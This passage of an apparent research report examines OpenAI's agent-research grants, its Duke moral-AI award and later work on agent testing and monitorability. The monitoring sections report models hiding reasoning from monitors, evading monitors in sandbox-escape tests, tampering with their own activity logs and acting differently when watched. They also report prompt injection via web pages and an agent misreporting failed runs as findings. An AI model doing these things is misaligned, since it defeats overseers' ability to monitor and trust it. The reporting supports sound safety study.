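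Both papers deal with subjects close to the call's, so without those acknowledgements they would have been easy to attribute to the wrong programme. Grants from the AI Safety Fund, a different programme, could cause the same confusion. Its grantees include Apollo Research, for tools to detect AI agents that scheme, meaning that they secretly work against the people they serve, and the Institute for Decentralized AI, for ways to oversee networks of many agents. Both projects fit the call's questions on automatic monitoring, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists them as recipients of that fund.

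### The nonprofit's 2024 tax return

OpenAI planned to choose the winners in February 2024, so the nonprofit's return for that year is the first in which payments could be expected. Even the smallest agent grant, $10,000, exceeded the $5,000 threshold for listing a US organisation.

In Schedule I of the return, OpenAI listed 22 grants and described none of them as research on agents.

| Purpose | Number of grants | Total |
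|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research | 14 | $4,927,000 |
| Other AI safety work | 2 | $1,333,333 |
| Education, farming, economic opportunity and other purposes | 6 | $1,350,000 |
| All grants | 22 | $7,610,333 |

Only four of the 22 are within the agent call's $100,000 limit, and their stated purposes don't match the call. Benefits Data Trust received $100,000 as an "OpenAI Economic Opportunity Prize". Digital Green Foundation received $100,000 for AI in small-scale farming, and Khan Academy received $100,000 to bring Khanmigo, its AI tutor, to school districts. Recidiviz received $50,000 under the vague label "OpenAI Foundation Day Grant", but nothing connects this grant to research on agents.

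Both grants for other AI safety work are far above the limit. The Center for AI Safety received $333,333, and Meridian Prime received $1 million for an "AI Safety Fund". This may be the fund that supported Apollo Research, but the return lists only the name.

The 22 entries add up to the amount the nonprofit reported for all its grants that year, so the total includes no unlisted awards. The nonprofit also answered "No" when asked whether it had given more than $5,000 to individuals in the United States, to any foreign organisation or to foreign individuals. It therefore reported no grants to winners who were independent researchers or based abroad. It reported no non-cash assistance, so any API credits must have come from another part of OpenAI.

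The nonprofit therefore didn't pay for the agent awards in 2024, unless it combined or mislabelled its grants. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. The nonprofit began the year with $21.1 million in net assets, gave almost three times as much as in 2023 and still had $14 million at the end.

Even if the nonprofit had paid the grants, that wouldn't have guaranteed a public account of the research. In the same return, the nonprofit stated that it "may" require recipients to report on their work, depending on the recipient and the type and size of the grant.

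### Who may have paid

The grants were most likely paid by one of OpenAI's operating companies, which don't itemise their giving. Even 50 agent grants of the maximum size would have cost only about a third of the $15 million in grants and credits that the companies gave in 2023.

Another OpenAI programme offers some support for this. In an open call for research on AI and mental health, OpenAI (2025) stated that OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company, would fund and administer the grants. These grants, of $5,000 to $100,000 each and up to $2 million in total, resembled the agent grants, but the call came two years later, after the group had been reorganised.

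Applicants to the cybersecurity programme must accept terms under which OpenAI OpCo, another of the companies, receives their proposals. This is weaker evidence of which company pays, because a different one may handle the paperwork, as the conflicting records of the Duke award suggest.

The Superalignment programme, by contrast, suggests that the nonprofit could have paid for the agent grants, because it paid for at least $4.9 million of the Superalignment grants. The programme is also the closest comparison in time: UMBC's *OpenAI research grants* (2023), a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, advertised it together with the agent call, with deadlines four weeks apart.

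The nonprofit may not have paid for all of the Superalignment grants, however. Its 2024 return shows only about half of the $10 million that OpenAI had announced. Schroeder de Witt, whose other funding includes two British government grants, acknowledged a Superalignment grant in 2025, but all 14 in the return went to organisations in the United States. An OpenAI company could have paid for his grant, the money could have reached him through an American university, or the nonprofit could have paid in another year.

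There are three other possible explanations for the missing agent grants:

- **The nonprofit recorded them under another name.** Tom's Guide described the agent grants as part of the Superalignment programme, and whoever prepared the tax return could have done the same. The amounts make this unlikely. The smallest Superalignment entry is $102,000, already above the agent call's limit, so an agent grant would have to be part of a larger sum, such as Stanford University's $524,000. The nonprofit didn't always combine grants in this way, as it listed two for the University of Michigan separately.
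- **The nonprofit paid later.** Compliance checks may have delayed some payments until 2025. In January 2026, the returns listed by ProPublica ended with 2024. If the nonprofit kept to its usual timetable, its 2025 return would have come out around November 2026 and could show any late payments. But the projects were short, so most winners would have had to finish their work before receiving any money.
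- **OpenAI never made the awards.** Shavit's statement is strong evidence against this. He said that OpenAI had "allocated" the grants, which isn't quite the same as paying them, and some of the selected proposals may have failed the compliance checks. It is much less likely that all of them did.

Other universities may list agent grants in public registers like Duke's, which could identify some of the winners. Independent researchers don't appear in such registers, so evidence of their grants would have to come from OpenAI or the researchers themselves.

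## What later research found on the call's questions

OpenAI wanted research that could influence how companies built agents within about a year. Almost three years after the call opened, researchers have made good progress on testing agents, and one company has given websites a working way to recognise its agent. Researchers know much less about how to make human approval meaningful. In its white paper, OpenAI hoped that people and monitors could check the reasoning agents write down, but that reasoning has become less dependable as models have improved.

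None of the studies below is known to name the agent grants in a funding statement, so none counts as an output of the call. Some are OpenAI's own research.

### Testing agents on real work

The call asked how to evaluate whether an agent suits a particular use and whether it meets a given threshold of reliability. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

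Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work because an employer can't tell from an average over many kinds of freelance work whether an agent can do one particular job. It gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

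Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 from the AI company Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met the easier requirements, so 65% is not the share of the work that Epoch could hand over to them.

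In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Finding the mistake required examining how the agent had worked, as with the fly-speed shortcut that Passi and Singh described.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and again none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* They included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's general index of AI capability, so a high score on the index doesn't show that a model can do this work.

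The scores exclude some work that agents already do well. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch's method can show that an agent isn't ready, but 11 tasks are too few to establish that one is reliable. If an agent completed all 11 perfectly, and they were a random sample of its work, its true failure rate could still be as high as 24% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 flawless runs.

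Few companies that sell agents publish tests of the agent itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Kolt, who criticised parts of the white paper's approach, is a senior author. The team began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people could use without programming skills. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and its emergency stop.

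Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 17% of all fields in the index, but for 56% of the fields on safety and social impact.

These numbers measure disclosure, and a company may have run good tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

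### Approval and default behaviours

Another of the call's questions was when an action should require explicit approval. Companies have started to answer this in their products. Staufer and colleagues found that agents for software developers need approval before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents need it only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, needs the user's approval at checkout. On the trip to Leeds, an agent like this would compare trains by itself and stop at the payment page, much as the white paper recommended.

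Other products give the user less control. Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, works on its own once it has a task. Users of five of the 30 agents can't easily step in until the agent has finished. Another five have a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions live.

With business agents, the human decision often comes earlier, when an employee sets up the agent and chooses its triggers, such as a new email or a change in a database. After that, the agent may run without anyone involved. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, requires approval by default when customers create an agent, but an agent that starts automatically can run without approval. The employee has then approved a general procedure and may never see the individual actions. The white paper's advice on approval mostly assumes that the user is present when the agent is about to act.

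Users may also not realise that they have started an agent. In the same chat window, one request may produce a written answer and the next may lead to actions on a website.

The call's second question on approval was how to give users enough context before they agree. The index can't answer this because Staufer and colleagues studied products and documents but didn't observe users. Passi and Singh's 7,230-word log suggests that showing people everything is not enough. Researchers could test alternatives by planting errors in some approval requests, such as a non-refundable fare that the user had ruled out. They could compare how often people notice the errors under different screen designs.

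Later research found less about defaults. The clearest finding is about honesty towards other people. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Companies that sell agent-building platforms generally leave disclosure to their business customers. Each developer still decides how an agent should weigh a cheap fare against a refundable one when the user hasn't mentioned either.

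### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Ten of the 30 agents in the index show their chain of thought and a detailed record of their actions, and another six show a summary of their reasoning. The call also asked how to ensure that this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the agent actually reached its decision, and the outlook on that question has worsened.

Researchers now usually study the problem as part of "monitorability". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, defines this in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning was a promising way to catch an intent to misbehave.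 They also warned that this opportunity might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

A chain of thought can lose its value in two ways. First, the model may become able to solve a problem without writing down the steps. If an AI travel agent can compare 40 fares without writing anything, the passenger can't read why it rejected the refundable one. Second, the model may become able to control what it writes and leave out the reasoning that matters.

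AISI has measured the first ability with maths problems that models had to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached only the six-minute level.

Evidence on the second ability has changed within a year. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still had trouble when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models what to omit, so its tests don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

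Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes of these abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training were better at reasoning without writing. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, could increase its control over what it writes, and so could training on text that other models had produced.

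These findings are worrying because developers lower perplexity to make models more capable. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a writer using the name draganover collects further evidence of the link and calls on all the leading AI companies to publish how perplexity relates to what their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

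Developers may be able to offset part of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between a train and a coach. The mutual information is one bit, the maximum here, if the agent's reasoning always reveals the choice, and zero if the reasoning reads the same either way.

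The method doesn't use a monitor during training, which is an advantage because a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to hide its misbehaviour. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tested it on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. In models that hadn't been altered this way, the extra training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

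However, reasoning can show what an agent will choose without explaining why. An agent that writes "I will book the 8.15" reveals what it will do, but not that it chose the train because of an instruction on a hotel's website. The results are encouraging, but they don't yet show that the method would work on the largest models or that it would reveal everything a user needs to know.

### Automatic monitoring

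The white paper was optimistic about automatic monitoring, and companies now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, reasoning or both. In the call, OpenAI asked how reliable such monitors are, which failures they should look for and when people still need to be involved.

AISI expected monitoring to become harder. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how oversight might degrade. AISI's page introducing the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says it drew on interviews with 25 experts. AISI then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible as it tested new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

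In one test, AISI told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. Recent models avoided detection more often than earlier ones, but the monitor still caught almost every attempt that required the most complicated actions, according to 凤凰网. AISI was testing what the models could do when instructed, and at least one was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would try to escape.

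Developers have reported similar findings. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI has reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, so written reasoning has still been useful in some real incidents.

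Testing monitors is harder if models behave differently when they believe someone is watching. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor. A deployer who tests a monitor may therefore overestimate how well it will work for customers.

AISI's primer lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as general things to look for. For the travel agent, these might be a ticket to the wrong Leeds, a hotel the passenger never asked for, and a false claim to a student discount. A monitor could check the first two against the passenger's request, but to catch the third it would also need information on whether she is a student.

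Agents also remain vulnerable to hostile text. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands. Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against such attacks for only seven of the 30 agents.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. This suggests that human overseers should concentrate on actions that look ordinary, need little planning and could do serious harm, such as a payment to the wrong account. No study described here measures how much human attention such actions need.

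### Identifying agents

One question in the call was how to verify an agent's identity in practice. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had given ChatGPT Agent a signing scheme very similar to the one in Shavit's talk. The agent uses an existing web standard to digitally sign each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI has published.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents to sign its requests. Seven agents publish stable names and network addresses that websites can use to recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. The company behind the agent Browser Use advertises that it can get past systems designed to block bots.

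Some companies have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, since websites can block agents they recognise. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, and shouldn't have to follow websites' rules for automated crawlers. Amazon disagreed, and threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent.

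A signature also doesn't fully meet the white paper's goal of tracing each agent to the person or company behind it. A rail company can use the published key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the key doesn't identify the person who gave the instruction. The rail company would need OpenAI's help to trace a fraudster who used stolen cards.

### Stopping an agent partway

Agents now commonly have a way to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found one documented for 20 of the 30 agents. Four others can act autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole system, even if only one agent has made a mistake.

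A harder question in the call was how an agent can fall back gracefully when someone interrupts it mid-task. A stop button alone could still leave the passenger stranded in Leeds. The index has no field for fallback plans, so it doesn't show whether companies have built them.

A small team could study this with a prototype by stopping a booking agent after each of its 20 steps, recording the state it left behind, and comparing ways of cleaning up. For instance, an agent that reserved both tickets before paying for either might leave fewer passengers stranded.

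### Indirect effects

The call listed correlated failures among the indirect effects. The index shows that the conditions for them exist, because almost all of its 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price change, an outage or a drop in safety at one supplier could affect many products.

If ten travel firms built agents on the same model, and that model had a 1% chance of a serious fault on any day, all ten would fail together on about 1% of days. If each firm used a different model with the same 1% risk, and the faults were independent, at least one firm would fail on almost 10% of days, but all ten would practically never fail at once. Using several models therefore makes failures more frequent, but each usually affects fewer firms. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between suppliers, which would help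 only if customers made different choices or could switch quickly.

Evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. They caution that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. An organisation can also experiment with agents without changing anyone's job.

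Epoch's results suggest one reason the effects might come late and then quickly. An agent that meets most of a task's requirements still needs a person to find and fix its mistakes, so the employer saves little. Once it meets all of them, the employer can hand the task over, as Epoch has partly done with basic charts. Hong and colleagues expect a much larger economic impact as agents meet all the requirements on more tasks. Their forecast is plausible, but it is based on one organisation's work and doesn't cover how many people would lose their jobs or find other work.

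### Which questions have answers

The table sorts the call's questions by how far this research answers them. "Answered" means someone has a method that works in practice, even if few companies use it. The last column gives a judgement on whether a project of three to eight months could have made useful progress.

| Question in the call | Position in late 2026 | Feasible in 3 to 8 months? |
|---|---|---|
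| How to evaluate an agent for a particular use | Answered: grade it on real samples of the job | Yes, for one profession |
| How to verify a threshold of reliability | Partly answered: repeated trials work, but rare failures are expensive to rule out | Yes, for one narrow task |
| Which actions need approval | Partly answered: some products ask before payments, log-ins or commands | Yes |
| How to make activity visible so that users can spot mistakes | Partly answered: many agents show their actions, but long logs are hard to check | Yes |
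| How to build reliable monitors, and what they should look for | Partly answered: monitors help, but newer models are harder to monitor | Yes, though the results would date quickly |
| How to verify an agent's identity | Partly answered: signatures can identify the product but not the user | Yes, as a prototype |
| What context users need before they approve | Open | Yes, as an experiment with volunteers |
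| Which defaults are safest | Open | Yes, for one kind of task |
| How to ensure that written reasoning is faithful | Open, and becoming harder | Only in small models |
| When human oversight is still necessary | Open | Unlikely |
| How to fall back gracefully after an interruption | Open | Yes, as a prototype |
| Indirect effects, such as correlated failures and job losses | Open | Only in part: effects on jobs take years to measure |

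A grant of up to $100,000 would have covered most of these projects, but researchers who started in February 2024 would have had few finished agents to study and would often have had to build their own. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

The work on written reasoning also required access that most applicants lacked. AISI could compare successive generations of leading models before their release, and OpenAI's researchers could study how their company trained its models. An outside team could have tested a training method on small models, as Bakker and Anwar's group later did, but it couldn't have known whether the results would hold for the models companies were about to sell.

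## The Duke award: money, dates and what was disclosed

OpenAI's award to Duke University is better documented than its grants on AI agents. Duke lists the project in its public register, and OpenAI's nonprofit reported giving the university $333,333 in 2022 and the same amount in 2023. Those amounts total $666,666, but Duke put the award at $1 million. The nonprofit's returns up to 2024 don't show the rest.

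### The investigators and their aim

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong is the grant's principal investigator. His Duke University staff profile lists "Making Moral AI" as a research grant from OpenAI LP for 2022 to 2026, which matches the register. Jana Schaich Borg, of Duke's Social Science Research Institute, is co-investigator. Press reports don't name Vincent Conitzer as an investigator, although he has written a book on moral AI with both of them.

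According to a Duke press release quoted by eWeek, the money was for algorithms that can predict people's moral judgments in cases "involving conflicts among morally relevant features in medicine, law, and business".

A morally relevant feature is a fact about a case that people think should count for or against a choice. Features conflict when they favour different choices. In medicine, one of two patients who need a kidney may be younger while the other has waited longer. In law, a judge deciding on bail might weigh the risk that a defendant will flee against the needs of children in the defendant's care. In business, a manager who must cut one job may choose between the least productive worker and the newest.

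Cases without a conflict would be a poor test of a model. If people care only about age and waiting time, almost everyone will give the kidney to a patient who is both younger and has waited longer. A model has to estimate how much weight people put on each feature only when one patient is younger and the other has waited longer.

The team had worked in medicine before. Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong together led the kidney pilot of 2020–21, according to Duke University. That pilot did not cover law or business.

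AI News described a more ambitious goal, a "moral GPS" that could guide people's ethical decisions. TechCrunch linked that idea to the pair's earlier studies and book, while the quoted aim of the award is only prediction. A guide could use predictions, but its designers would also have to decide when a user should follow the majority's view.

### Two payments

| Year | All grants by the nonprofit | Paid to Duke | Stated purpose |
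|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $75,000 | $75,000 at most | Not applicable: the award had not begun |
| 2022 | $363,333 | $333,333 | "Research Support" |
| 2023 | $2,641,712 | $333,333 | "Research AI Morality" |
| 2024 | $7,610,333 | Nothing | Not applicable |

The 2022 return did not indicate that Duke was studying morality. In describing the year's work, OpenAI wrote that it had formed partnerships with Duke and other research organisations to sponsor studies of AI's impact, and gave the example of research on how language models could affect the US economy. Anyone who read that passage alongside the label "Research Support" might have assumed that Duke was studying jobs.

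The link between the 2022 payment and "Making Moral AI" is therefore an inference, but the evidence for it is strong. The project began in July 2022, and the payment matches the 2023 one to the dollar. Three payments of that size would total $999,999, one dollar short of the $1 million in the press release.

Duke received 92% of the nonprofit's grant money in 2022. The only other grant that year was $30,000 to a company, NYX Arts, for community engagement on the impact of AI. The payment to Duke was more than seven times the nonprofit's total income of $44,485 for the year, so the nonprofit must have drawn on its reserves. It still had $18.6 million in net assets at the end of the year.

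By 2023 the nonprofit was giving away much more, and Duke's share fell to 13%. In that year's return, OpenAI still named Duke first among its recent partners, ahead of New York University's journalism institute, the American Journalism Project and the charity Operation HOPE.

### The missing third

If OpenAI meant to pay once for each year of the project, the third payment would have fallen in 2024, but none of the 22 grants in that year's return went to Duke. The nonprofit was still making payments of this kind, since it reported giving the Center for AI Safety $333,333 in both 2023 and 2024. It also can't have paid the missing sum before the project began, because its grants for all of 2021 came to less than a quarter of that amount.

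The most likely explanation is that OpenAI paid late. If the researchers spent the first two payments more slowly than planned, OpenAI may have held back the last one until they needed it. In that case, the last payment should appear in the nonprofit's return for 2025 or a later year.

The register lists OpenAI LP as the source of the award, so one of OpenAI's companies may have paid instead, in cash or API credits. Both known payments were entirely in cash.

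Alternatively, OpenAI may never have paid the last third, for example because the two sides agreed to reduce the award. The register lists the project as lasting four years instead of three, which is some evidence that it didn't end early.

Even for the two known payments, it isn't certain whose money OpenAI used. The nonprofit reported no gifts or grants from its companies in 2023, but one of them, OpenAI Global LLC, reimbursed it for $535,966 of expenses. The return doesn't itemise those expenses. They may have been building costs unrelated to Duke, because the nonprofit was also leasing property to that company.

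### Two end dates

TechCrunch reported that the grant would end in 2025, but Duke University gives the end date as 30 June 2026. A three-year award that began on 1 July 2022 would have ended on 30 June 2025, one year before the date Duke gives.

That gap suggests a one-year extension. American universities often ask funders for a "no-cost extension", which gives researchers more time to spend the same money. A project that needs to recruit volunteers, collect their judgments and test a model on new cases can easily fall behind. The extension is an inference, because neither the register nor the press reports mention one. OpenAI and Duke could instead have agreed from the start to spread three years of funding over four, or OpenAI could have added money later.

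An extension would also be consistent with the missing payment. At the planned rate of $333,333 a year, the two known payments would have lasted until the end of June 2024. The team would have had to spend at half that rate to make them last until June 2026. Either the work went much more slowly than planned, or the researchers received more money than the returns show.

### How the award became news

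On 22 November 2024, nine days after OpenAI signed its 2023 return, TechCrunch published *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’*. When its reporter asked OpenAI about the payment, a spokesperson pointed to the press release, which showed that the $333,333 was part of a three-year, $1 million grant.

Duke had therefore announced the award before the press noticed it in the tax return. TechCrunch, eWeek and heise online all cite the release without giving its title or date, so Duke could have issued it at any time between the award and 22 November 2024.

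The release may be Duke University's *For Duke Researchers, Internal Seed Funding Yields a Robust Harvest*, an article about how small internal grants help Duke researchers win larger outside ones. Duke lists it as news about the 2020–21 team. The article concerns an internal scheme called Collaboratories, which Schaich Borg named alongside OpenAI when she disclosed her funding. An article covering several projects would also fit heise online's report that the release discussed a comparison of the moral side of AI use in China and the United States. This evidence is circumstantial, and the release could be a different document.

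Reporters could have found the first payment as early as about November 2023, if OpenAI filed its 2022 return on the same timetable as the later ones. But the return described the payment as "Research Support", which is unremarkable for a university. The later description, "Research AI Morality", was more likely to catch a reporter's eye, and TechCrunch put "AI morality" in its headline.

### "Will not be able to talk"

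TechCrunch also emailed Sinnott-Armstrong, who replied in November 2024 that he "will not be able to talk" about the work. His reply doesn't show that OpenAI had forbidden him to discuss it.

He might have signed a confidentiality agreement, wanted to wait until his results were ready to publish, or had no time for an interview. He gives no reason in the reply as quoted, and his wording could mean either a legal restriction or a polite refusal. The agreement between OpenAI and Duke isn't public.

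The English version of heise online's report paraphrased his reply as saying he was "not allowed" to talk about his work. That implies a ban, which his own words don't establish.

Other evidence makes a ban on all discussion unlikely. Duke announced the award, and Schaich Borg named OpenAI as a funder in her slides. If an agreement restricted the team, it must have allowed Duke to announce the grant and the team to speak publicly about related ideas. It could still have covered unpublished results, data or technical details.

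Under its general grant policy, the nonprofit may ask for a written agreement and reports. The policy doesn't require recipients to publish their findings or prevent them from doing so.

### Errors in later coverage

Later reports repeated TechCrunch's main facts but introduced mistakes. AI News, for example, called the grant new. eWeek wrote that information about the grant "has not been publicized", though its article quoted the university's press release.

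Heise online was also wrong to describe Sinnott-Armstrong's professorship as OpenAI-funded. He holds the Chauncey Stillman professorship of practical ethics. The same report described the research as commissioned by OpenAI, which usually means that the client specifies the work, but Duke classes the award as a research grant. Without seeing the agreement, nobody outside OpenAI and Duke can tell how much say OpenAI had over the questions or methods.

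"Research AI Morality" and "Making Moral AI" are two names for the same grant, so adding $333,333 to $1 million would count the same money twice.

OpenAI has also funded work at Duke University through a partnership, under which the university selected four projects on using AI to study and improve how scientists do research. Sinnott-Armstrong is on one of the teams, led by Brinnae Bent, which is working on collaboration between academic fields. If he thanks OpenAI in a future paper without naming a grant, the money could have come from that partnership instead of "Making Moral AI".

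## How a model of human moral judgment is built

When OpenAI's award began, the Duke team already had a method for predicting moral judgments. It is a form of preference elicitation, which means asking people to choose between cases and inferring from their choices what they value and how much.

The team developed the method on kidney allocation, which Sinnott-Armstrong considered a relatively simple problem. A hospital committee has time to think and a list of facts about each patient, whereas a self-driving car would have to identify the people on the pavement in an instant. The main early study is *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), by Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues including Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and the computer scientist John Dickerson. They ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017 and named several funders, but not OpenAI, so the study is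 background to the award rather than one of its outputs.

### Choosing the features

Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account, and four that it ought not to. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Age received 80 mentions as a fact that should count and 10 as one that shouldn't. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Dependents came fourth, with only 18 and 5, so the researchers kept only the first three.

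The researchers had used age as an example in their instructions, which made participants more likely to mention it. People answering an open question also mention only what comes to mind. Few participants mentioned criminal records, but more might have wanted them to count if asked directly.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a longer procedure, in which researchers would merge duplicate answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and show the edited list to new participants. In the team's preliminary surveys, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney. Almost everyone accepted urgency and time on the waiting list as factors, but people disagreed about criminal records and dependents.

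A model that never receives a patient's race can't use it directly. Sinnott-Armstrong made a stronger claim in an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, saying that computers "can't be biased" if nobody enters race into the data. He and Skorburg are more careful in their paper, where they point out that a model using postcodes could still disadvantage black patients, because postcodes correlate with race and wealth. They suggest comparing the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and correcting the model for any difference.

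### Profiles and pairwise comparisons

Freedman and colleagues gave each feature two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The three features combine to make eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs.

The researchers turned each pair into a pairwise comparison, a question that shows two options and asks which should be preferred. A new group of 289 people answered all 28 questions, making 8,092 choices. Half of the participants saw each pair of patients in reverse order, so that a habit of picking the upper one wouldn't distort the results.

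According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, people seem to be better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much weight each should have in a conflict. That is a reason not to rely on asking people for the weights directly, even though asking would be quicker.

Ten features with two values each would make 1,024 profiles and 523,776 pairs. That is too many to compare, so researchers have to select the pairs they will learn most from. On a later website, the Duke team also let people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, which helps to identify the differences people consider too small to matter.

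### Fitting the model

To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a match between two players. Each profile has a weight, w, and the probability that a person chooses patient A over patient B is:

P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

If A has a weight of 3 and B has a weight of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A three times out of four. Weights of 30 and 10 would give the same prediction, because only the ratio matters.

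Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The researchers give an example with three patients, a, b and c. Out of 100 people, 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. The best weights are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. With a's weight fixed at 1, only two weights can be adjusted, and no choice of them matches all three results exactly.

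The real survey gave these results:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
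| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The top patient's weight is more than four times the second's, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first over the second. Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean saving the first patient is four times as important, because the weights depend on how often people choose a patient, not on how strongly they prefer that patient. If everyone slightly preferred one patient, that patient's weight would still be enormous.

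Eight separate weights are no help with a ninth kind of patient. The researchers therefore also fitted a version that calculates each patient's weight from the features. It gives every patient a score, s:

s = β_1 x_1 + β_2 x_2 + β_3 x_3

Each x is 1 if the patient is 70, drinks heavily or has had skin cancer, and 0 otherwise. Each β is the weight of that feature. The patient's overall weight is e^s, where e is the constant 2.718. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

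P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

This is the logistic function, which turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

The published estimates imply feature weights of −2.42 for being 70, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −1.23 for skin cancer. (The study's table appears to pair some estimates with the wrong profiles. They fit the formula only when read in the order of the profiles' ID numbers.)

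Suppose patient A is 30, drinks heavily and has skin cancer in remission, while patient B is 70, rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy. Age favours A, but drinking and cancer favour B.

- A's score is −2.03 − 1.23 = −3.26.
- B's score is −2.42.
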